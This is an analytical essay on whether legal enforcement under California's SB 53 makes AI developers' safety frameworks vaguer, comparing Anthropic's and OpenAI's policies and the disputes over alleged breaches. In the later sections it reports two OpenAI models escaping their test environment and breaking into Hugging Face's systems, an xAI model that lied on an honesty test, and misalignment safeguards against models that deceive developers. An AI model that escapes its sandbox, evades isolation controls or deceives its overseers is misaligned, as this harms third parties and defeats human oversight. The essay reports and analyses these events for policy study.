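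Whether enforcement reduces planning depends on what the firm would have done by itself. Coglianese and Lazer separate firms' willingness to plan from their willingness to carry out the plan:

- If firms would do both, no mandate is necessary.
- If they would carry out a good plan but don't bother to look for one, the government need only require planning. This is the theory behind the Massachusetts toxics law, TURA.
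- If they plan willingly but balk at the cost of carrying the plan out, the government has to enforce implementation. It also has to see into the planning, because firms now have a reason to hide what they found.
- If they would do neither, the government has to enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case, and it demands the most of the regulator.

Developers that voluntarily published detailed frameworks resemble the willing planners in the third case, while those that signed the Seoul commitments and published nothing look more like those in the fourth. The hypothesis is much more plausible for the willing planners, since a company that had written nothing has no commitments to make vaguer. The same law could make the best frameworks vaguer and lead other companies to write their first.

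The design of the law matters too. Coglianese and Lazer favour involving the regulator early when nobody can say in advance what makes a good plan, or when firms might treat planning as a "paper exercise". Both conditions hold for frontier AI. The number of staff needed, which is the usual objection to having regulators approve plans, is less of a problem here. The US rule on worker safety at chemical plants covers more than 25,000 facilities, while only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks. An agency that wanted to read them all would run short of expertise before it ran short of time.

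### Compliance on paper

Companies sometimes respond to a law by creating documents, offices and procedures that show attention to it but change little about how they work. Scholars of law and organisations call this symbolic or cosmetic compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to ambiguous civil rights laws. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which signalled compliance whether or not they affected hiring. Coglianese and Lazer warn that some firms may also join voluntary schemes merely as "a public relations ploy".

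Symbolic compliance can be specific, since a company can easily keep exact promises about committees and meeting minutes. If a legal duty led companies to add such promises, anyone who only counted specific commitments would record an improvement.

### Reasons to write more, or more exactly

Even a small risk of a penalty for falling short of the legal minimum can outweigh the savings from vagueness. In the worked example, vague wording saved the company $48,000 a year when it faced only the fine. If the vague text also carried a 10% yearly chance of a $1 million penalty for an inadequate document, the expected cost would be $100,000 a year, which is more than the saving. The size of this risk depends on how much the law requires. California sets a low minimum, so the risk is small for any framework that covers all ten topics at reasonable length.

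**Vague commitments can create legal risk for the company.** A company that promised "appropriate" testing may have to defend its judgement after an accident, when the right test looks obvious, whereas one that promised four weeks of testing and did it can produce the dates. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of a framework under SB 53 "remains legally unclear", and this uncertainty can hurt the company as well as the state. Industry critics also complained about unclear standards. Albergotti quotes an analyst for the trade group Chamber of Progress who called the bill "a compliance minefield without clear standards".

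A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a promise that is easy to keep and precise enough for the company to prove it has kept it, such as "an outside laboratory will test each new model for at least one day". Enforcement would then make the commitment weaker but more specific. This outcome would count against the hypothesis, which predicts fewer or less specific commitments, even though the public would be no safer.

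Suppose one developer tests its models for six weeks, a second for three weeks and a third not at all, and none discloses this. Customers assume that each is average, so the six-week developer gains by disclosing its testing. Customers then think less of the two silent developers, so the three-week developer gains by disclosing too. Customers can now infer that the remaining developer does no testing. Economists call this unraveling. It works only if customers care about testing, know that the company has something to reveal and believe what it says.

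Customers have more reason to rely on a promise that would be expensive to break, so a legal penalty can raise the value of a specific promise as well as its cost. A $1 million fine has little effect on either, but a proven breach that cost hundreds of millions would affect both. Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors could use frameworks to judge a developer's exposure to risk, and that companies building products on a model could use them to judge what liability they might inherit.

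A developer that writes less about safety in 2026 may be worried about politicians or shareholders rather than the fine. Anthropic warns in its filing for a stock market listing that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mowshowitz reads the filing as an attempt to make Anthropic sound like a normal company and to play down how much it would give up for safety.

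When one company commits to a measure, the others find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Karnofsky expects good reports from one company to put pressure on the rest, though how much will depend on how worried people are about AI. A law makes companies easier to compare by requiring every large developer to publish on the same topics. It also reduces the disadvantage of being the only company with a costly plan, which may help to explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53, including its penalties, and said the law would formalise what many developers already did.

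Competition can also weaken companies' commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy as an excuse to weaken their own. Stelling and colleagues point out that clauses measuring a model's risk against competitors' models could let standards slip across the industry.

The hypothesis compares an enforceable promise with the voluntary one that the company would otherwise have made, but a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it likes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that developers define what safety means, judge whether they have achieved it and revise their commitments unilaterally. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic argued that a company has not committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". A company may make a bold promise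 because it can withdraw it freely. If the law leads the company to delete a promise that it would have abandoned anyway, the public loses less than it appears to.

SB 53 also lets developers revise their frameworks, which weakens a company's reason to be vague, because it mainly has to fear breaches it didn't foresee. A developer confident of spotting problems in time might write precise thresholds and raise them when necessary, so the loosening would appear in later revisions instead of the first version.

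### Predictions that separate the explanations

A vaguer framework fits several of these accounts, so the details of the change matter more than the fact of it.

| What to look at | If legal exposure makes companies write less | If something else explains the change |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Wording loosens as a law passes or takes effect. | Wording loosens when a model nears a threshold or a rival weakens its plan. |
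| Document | The enforceable document is looser than the voluntary one. | Both loosen together, or the voluntary one loosens more. |
| Type of promise | Dates, numbers and named officials go first, even where the company knows exactly what it does. | Vagueness gathers where the science is unsettled, which suggests honest uncertainty. |
| Companies | Developers covered by the law loosen their plans and others don't. | Both groups change alike. |
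| Conduct | The company continues a practice but stops promising it. | The company drops the practice and the promise together, which suggests cost or competition. |
| Amendments | Wording is vague from the start. | Wording stays precise until it is about to bind, and then the company changes it. |
| New commitments | Companies add little that an outsider could check. | Companies cover topics they used to skip, which suggests a content floor, or add exact procedures with no limits on risk, which suggests symbolic compliance. |

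Comparing two documents from the same company is especially useful because the company's competitors and scientific uncertainty are the same for both. Anthropic's FCF and RSP allow an imperfect version of this comparison. The FCF, the compliance document, might be leaner because it has a narrower job. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the RSP reflects what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. The RSP also carries some legal risk, because California bans misleading statements.

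Timing is harder to interpret, because developers knew the laws were coming months before they took effect, and in those months their models improved and their rivals released new ones. If a company kept up a practice after dropping its promise to do so, that would be stronger evidence of legal caution, but usually only its own staff or an auditor could confirm that the practice had continued.

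## How developers' frameworks changed as the laws arrived

The largest American developers each published or revised a framework in the nine months before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the nonprofit's grading of AI companies, lists the versions then current: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), Anthropic's RSP 2.2 (May), Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July), xAI's Risk Management Framework (August) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September).

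The scores that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025, with a median of 18%, serve as a baseline. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. Those passages had little room to become vaguer, so any effect of the law should show up mainly in the clauses that were still exact, such as test schedules, numerical thresholds and conditions for a pause.

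### Anthropic's second document

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). California can penalise Anthropic for departing from the FCF. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) stayed voluntary, so only the law's ban on misleading statements applies to it.

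The FCF, which is enforceable, covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary RSP. Anthropic says the FCF addresses cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control by AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In February 2026, as Williams and Freund noted, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations from the RSP. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all of these, so the law gave Anthropic a reason to keep them in the FCF. But the RSP has a threshold for automating AI research, which SB 53 does not list and Anthropic did not mention when describing the FCF.

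The RSP has stricter rules on amendments than the FCF. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the earlier requirements for board approval, consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and prompt publication. In the FCF, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that this clause follows SB 53 almost word for word. Anthropic seems to have copied the legal minimum into the enforceable document and kept the more demanding procedure in the voluntary one, as the hypothesis predicts.

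Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the FCF has become looser. Anthropic issued four versions between December 2025 and July 2026 and listed the changes, but it has removed the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts it. Zhu points out that readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot verify it. Changes to the voluntary policy, the RSP, are easier to track because Anthropic keeps every version online and has published marked-up comparisons for all its revisions since May 2025 except the largest.

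### The rewrite of the voluntary policy

That largest revision came on February 24, 2026, two months after Anthropic separated the documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this language and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

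The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and promises to grade itself on them openly. The Risk Reports assess how dangerous Anthropic's models are overall, including some that it uses only internally. The table compares the RSP that applied before the FCF existed with the July 2026 version.

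| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a dangerous model | Anthropic will not train or deploy it | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards and it does not; otherwise it "would strongly consider" a pause | Looser |
| AI dramatically accelerates AI research | At minimum, security that protects the model weights against theft by states | Experimental security projects, central logs of AI development and alignment tests; security against states becomes an industry recommendation | Looser |
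| A model can do the work of an entry-level researcher | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such threshold | Removed |
| A model can help novices make biological or chemical weapons | Protections against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers | The same protections or stronger ones | Kept |
| Public reporting | Release of "key materials" on evaluation and deployment | A Risk Report every three to six months | More specific |
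| Outside review | Input from outside experts | A review by a body with no financial interest in Anthropic, if a model passes the research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted | More specific |

The voluntary document therefore became looser on its most consequential promise, to hold back a dangerous model. But in some places the new RSP has more dates and numbers, which should have been the first things cut if fear of liability had driven the drafting. For example, Anthropic commits to sending outside reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board, and gives them 30 days to comment.

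In July 2026, Anthropic made one of its promises both weaker and more exact. It had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give other staff with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. An auditor could easily check the number, but fewer people may see the full report.

Most of the new exact promises concern documents and procedures. Anthropic could publish every report on time and still release a model that it considered too dangerous, provided it explained its reasons. If it relied on the risk posed by rivals, its board and the Trust would also have to approve the report. A reader could have called such a release a breach of the old policy.

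### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

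Its other reason was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold with demanding requirements. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He thought Anthropic could have met the matching security requirements only by pausing, potentially for years, or by a comparable slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the entry-level researcher threshold. But it admitted that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked.

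Karnofsky also defended flexible policies. He argued that a binding commitment helps if its author has foreseen the future correctly, but otherwise can direct effort to the wrong safeguard, encourage staff to meet only the letter of a rule they think unreasonable, and provoke a backlash against safety work. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, and thought embarrassment and poor performance reviews would still push people to meet them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two Roadmap goals by launching its experimental security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects. Nonbinding goals can therefore be specific enough to grade, although launching a project is easier than making it work.

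Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive on closer reading. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and its old promise to do so had an escape clause. In the first RSP, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

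In Williams and Freund's reading, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals had none, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. They thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise that the company would not follow. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they criticised how much the new reports rely on Anthropic's own account. They argued that Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap goals or a board vote before it deployed its most capable models.

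Critics online were harsher. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had said the RSP bound the company. Another said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions, and that removing the if-then structure was not an ordinary update to a living document. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

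Both the critics and Williams and Freund also used the collective action argument to call for regulation. They argued that if being careful alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should press harder for rules that bind everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would require developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had mitigated them and answer to a government agency with the authority to act. Under such a law, companies would define much less of their duty themselves.

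### A number that Anthropic kept

The threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's RSP is the best counterexample to the idea that developers under legal pressure give up exact promises. In February 2026 Anthropic set it at the point where a model could enable two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic redefined the threshold in April and again in July.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can reach the threshold in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires two findings:

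- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, which together give a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress requires an 81-fold scaleup in one year, not 18-fold.

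The threshold still involves some judgement, since Anthropic decides what it "expects", and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define. The July revision also narrowed the threshold, so that it does not count as crossed if AI merely keeps overall progress constant by preventing a slowdown, however much slower progress would have been without AI.

Even so, Anthropic made the threshold more precise after SB 53 took effect. Readers had noticed that the February wording could mean either double the progress in AI capabilities or double the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities.

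Anthropic would now face much milder consequences for admitting that it had crossed this threshold. Under version 2.2, dramatic acceleration would have required security against theft by states. Under version 3.4, it triggers work on the Roadmap's goals and an outside review of any heavily redacted report. It can require a delay only when Anthropic has a clear lead or when all the relevant rivals have strong safeguards. If Karnofsky is right that the old consequences distorted the company's assessments, Anthropic should now judge more candidly whether it has crossed the threshold. But the fact that Anthropic kept the number is weak evidence about whether a company would keep an exact threshold that could force it to stop. The number is also in the RSP, so California could not penalise Anthropic for failing to follow it.

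### OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI published its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. It is now OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it maintains for the EU Code. Critics had already accused OpenAI of breaking its voluntary Preparedness Framework, in a dispute over what the wording required. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. By Zhu's count, the Preparedness Framework had gone through only two versions by September 2026, and the second dates from April 2025, so OpenAI did not loosen its voluntary policy as SB 53 took effect.

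OpenAI also did not loosen its main threshold for biological weapons when it wrote the enforceable document. In both that document and the Preparedness Framework, the test is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. The new document specifies that novices have a basic technical background and that the model's assistance is compared with the tools available in 2021. It also sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks and three for loss of control.

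OpenAI is less exact about what happens when a model reaches a tier. It says it implements "appropriate" mitigations tailored to the model. A model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels "is not deployed" until OpenAI has reduced that risk sufficiently, but OpenAI judges what is acceptable by reviewing the tiers and adding "appropriate safety margins". It uses the tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and decides whether a model has reached a tier through a "holistic judgment" of the available evidence. An outsider who proved that a model had reached the second tier for biology would still have to prove that OpenAI's safeguards were inappropriate.

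Legal requirements widened what the frameworks cover, but not all of the coverage is specific. OpenAI covers harmful manipulation, such as the use of models in influence operations, as the EU Code requires, but it sets no tiers for it and calls its approach "exploratory". It is more specific about information security, where it says its programme is aligned with four named international standards. This matches the pattern Stelling and colleagues found, in which companies can be more exact where people in an established field have already worked out what to promise.

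The document is mostly in the present tense. It says, for example, that OpenAI "maintains" a plan for safety incidents and protects model weights with encryption and access controls. Zhu treats such sentences as the strongest kind of commitment, reasoning that a company that describes a standing practice in a policy commits itself to continuing it. A court might agree, since SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks. But OpenAI says the document records its "current" processes, so it could argue that it described a practice without promising to continue it.

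OpenAI may do more outside testing than its framework requires. When it documents why a risk is acceptable, it commits to drawing on outside experts only "as available and appropriate". Yet in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it leads all companies on risk assessment, partly because it works with a diverse range of external testers. Legal caution would produce this gap, but so would a wish to keep testing flexible. The institute graded what companies did and didn't try to explain why they worded their frameworks as they did.

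### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework on September 22, 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53. That version dropped its "2x" figure and the names of its councils. The company may have been anticipating the law, since companies were already lobbying over the bill. But the same version also let the company weigh a model's risk against that of rival models, which suggests that its drafters were also considering competition.

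Before SB 53 applied, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive and the only one with thresholds based on outcomes. It also criticized Meta for planning to act only at too high a level of risk and for not making clear who would decide. By October 2026, Meta had renamed the framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and reached version 2.1, according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's ranking between the last two editions.

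xAI fell from fourth to seventh over the same period and received a failing grade. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute had credited it with numerical thresholds but found that it did not specify what safeguards would follow if a model crossed one. An exact number with no consequence attached does not bind a company to much. xAI has also revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes, the only developer in Zhu's study of which this is true. SB 53 would have required a published justification for any of those revisions that was material and took place after January 1, 2026.

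The institute's rankings cover companies' safety work as a whole, so they cannot show whether a framework's wording improved. Two developers subject to the same Californian duty moved in opposite directions in the rankings after it began. Mistral, the leading European company the institute graded, came last overall, even though the EU has the most demanding rules. The EU could not yet enforce those rules when the index came out in July 2026.

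### Did the laws cause the loosening?

Frameworks were getting weaker before any law could punish a breach. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' published accounts did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

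These figures probably overstate the drift somewhat. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. An AI system did the first round of coding, and reruns by AI coders mostly agreed with one another, but no second person coded the changes independently. The figures also pool revisions from before and after the laws, so they show that developers tend to loosen their frameworks, but not that SB 53 sped this up.

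Anthropic made a promise exact enough for a breach to be provable, breached it, and then loosened it, with no regulator involved. Its first RSP required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, about two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest round three days late. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed tests. It also dropped a requirement to leave a sixfold safety margin between tested models and dangerous ones, after admitting that it had not designed some tests to establish that margin. It concluded, among other lessons, that its policies needed more flexibility.

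That is the mechanism the hypothesis describes, driven only by the company's own review and its public reputation. A fine would presumably add to the pressure, but the mechanism can operate without one, so a similar edit made in 2026 would not by itself be evidence that the law was responsible.

Some edits came just as a commitment was about to apply. In May 2025, the month it first put the protections of its next security standard into effect, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard had to withstand. In February 2026 it removed the entry-level researcher threshold, two weeks after reporting that it could no longer easily rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Both edits fit the explanation that companies loosen a promise when a model gets close to triggering it. Anthropic explained the first edit by saying that few employees could steal a model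 and that the main danger was misuse by many outside users. That may be correct, but the timing would have been the same if Anthropic had made the edit because the standard was too expensive to meet.

Karnofsky's dates also suggest that SB 53 did not prompt the rewrite. He says he began pushing for it in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law, and none of his reasons concerns legal liability, though a company would be unlikely to advertise that motive. Competition explains the new conditions about rivals better than liability does, because Anthropic could have removed its legal exposure without mentioning rivals. Scientific uncertainty explains why Anthropic stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need, but not why it would no longer promise to wait until it had worked out those safeguards.

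Anthropic had the law in mind when it wrote the new RSP. It explains in a footnote that "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning there and that separate compliance documents deal with SB 53's definition. Two of the leading developers decided that they needed a separate document for regulators, and this is the change most clearly due to the laws. If Anthropic had adopted RSP 2.2 as its framework under SB 53, its promise not to deploy a dangerous model without safeguards would have become enforceable on January 1. It could still have deleted the promise in February, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it published both on the day of the change anyway. The separation would have been worse for the public if Anthropic had released a model in breach of the old promise before changing it, because California could have sued over the release only if the promise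 had been in the enforceable document.

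## What happens when a breach of a vague framework is alleged

When critics first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, in February 2026, the company had not yet published a separate compliance document. The accusation therefore concerned its Preparedness Framework and depended on a clause that OpenAI itself called ambiguous.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report. A High model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, which the company considers necessary but not sufficient for the rating. OpenAI applied the rating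 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model qualified.

Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that a High rating under the framework triggers four kinds of protection: tighter security, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, help for cyber defenders, and safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model heavily for its own research. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, perhaps by deceiving them or hiding what it can do.

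The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. The group argued that the release broke a commitment that SB 53 had made binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance".

The company had already conceded in a note in the system card that the clause's wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression that safeguards will be required" for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. It said it had meant to require safeguards only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

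| | The critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the misalignment safeguards | A High cybersecurity rating and heavy internal use | The same, plus long-range autonomy |
| What the state would have to prove | That OpenAI rated the model High, used it heavily and lacked adequate safeguards | All of that, and that the model could work independently for long periods |
| Main evidence | OpenAI's published statements | Tests of autonomy, which OpenAI admits are not robust |

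Critics read OpenAI's own report as strong evidence of the breach. The company monitored its staff's use of the model, but not in real time. It acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it shows that its protections are sufficient.

On OpenAI's reading, the case depends on how autonomous the model was, and the evidence in the system card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that its own results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI concluded from proxy tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

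OpenAI gave the model a High cyber capability rating even though it could not show that the model had that capability. It could not reliably measure the model's autonomy either, but decided that the safeguards were unnecessary. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyberattacks, it might have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. In the Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. These are mostly critics of OpenAI, but their reading has some support from the company, which admits in its note that a reader could naturally understand the clause their way.

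The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have narrowed the clause, published a justification and released the model the next day. It could hardly defend the note as such an amendment, because it presented the note as an explanation of the existing text and promised to change the text later.

### Whether the July models were "Critical"

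In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached "Critical", the level above High.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI pledged to "halt further development" of such a model until it had "specified" safeguards and security standards for that level. Calvin understood this to mean that OpenAI must implement the safeguards before it continues. Taken literally, the pledge might let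 OpenAI resume once it had written down the safeguards and standards.

Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that a plain reading supported this, because the model had worked independently over a weekend and tried different ways in. But he also pointed out a possible defence, which is that the first route requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", and those used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. The second route, as Nolan summarises it, has no such condition, but OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was new or the target well defended. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident did not qualify, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

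OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level. It promised a review with outside advisers and a technical report. In August it published a report acknowledging that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. In September it rated a different model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI can therefore apply the Critical threshold when it chooses to, but outsiders had been unable to determine whether the July models met it.

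OpenAI's February explanation also made its position harder to defend in July, because narrowing the clause to escape one accusation had given critics a clearer test for the next. OpenAI had said that High cyber capability combined with long-range autonomy did require the misalignment safeguards. It rated GPT-5.6 High, and the models in the incident had reportedly operated independently for days. Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now".

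The framework's legal status had also changed by then, because OpenAI had published its compliance document in May. Nolan reported in February that the Preparedness Framework was binding under California law, but in July called it voluntary. If the new document has replaced the framework under SB 53, California cannot penalise OpenAI simply for failing to halt development at the Critical level. The state would have to show that OpenAI misled people about its policy, or find an equivalent promise in the new document.

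### Why SB 53's incident rules did not cover the event

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The likely reason is the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control over a model or theft of model weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the known harm in July was far smaller than the law's definition of such a risk requires. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

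The last category in the definition does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the July incident fell into this category, since OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability rather than their willingness to deceive. The state evidently did not take that view.

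The reporting duty is separate from the duty to follow a framework, so an event too small to report can still reveal a breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier SB 1047 instead. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

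### A more exact promise and a simpler accusation

In its compliance document, OpenAI committed to assigning each new model numbered risk tiers, including one for loss of control. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

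OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fitted regulatory requirements. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so testing under it could not make up for the missing assessment.

Anyone can check this accusation by searching three documents for a number. OpenAI still has possible defences, since it may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, and its document leaves it some discretion over when to use them. But SB 53 also requires it to publish summaries of its assessments. OpenAI would have to explain why the summaries were missing or why the system cards were enough, unless it made no assessments, in which case it would have to explain why its framework allowed that.

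Even when a commitment sets an exact number, the company can dispute whether it applies to a particular model. According to Gallagher, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a company could try the same defence under it.

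Google made a looser commitment to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said those for Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model. It later said it had run additional safety evaluations. Gallagher suspects Deep Think was running on a newer model, which Google announced a week later. The xAI dispute was about which models the rule covered, but to judge Google's compliance, outsiders also had to find out which model it was using and what tests it had run.

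### What California's Attorney General has done

As of December 6, 2026, there was no public sign that California had imposed a penalty or issued guidance under SB 53. After the February accusation, the Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. His office then served OpenAI with a subpoena and continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

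California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because "unlawful" can include breaches of other statutes, the case could still involve SB 53.

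Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A general assurance can be too vague to enforce as a promise but still mislead people if the company's conduct differs enough from it. Vague wording therefore protects a company less against a claim of deception than against a claim that it broke a specific commitment. Bonta can also argue that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance without showing that the company promised anything.

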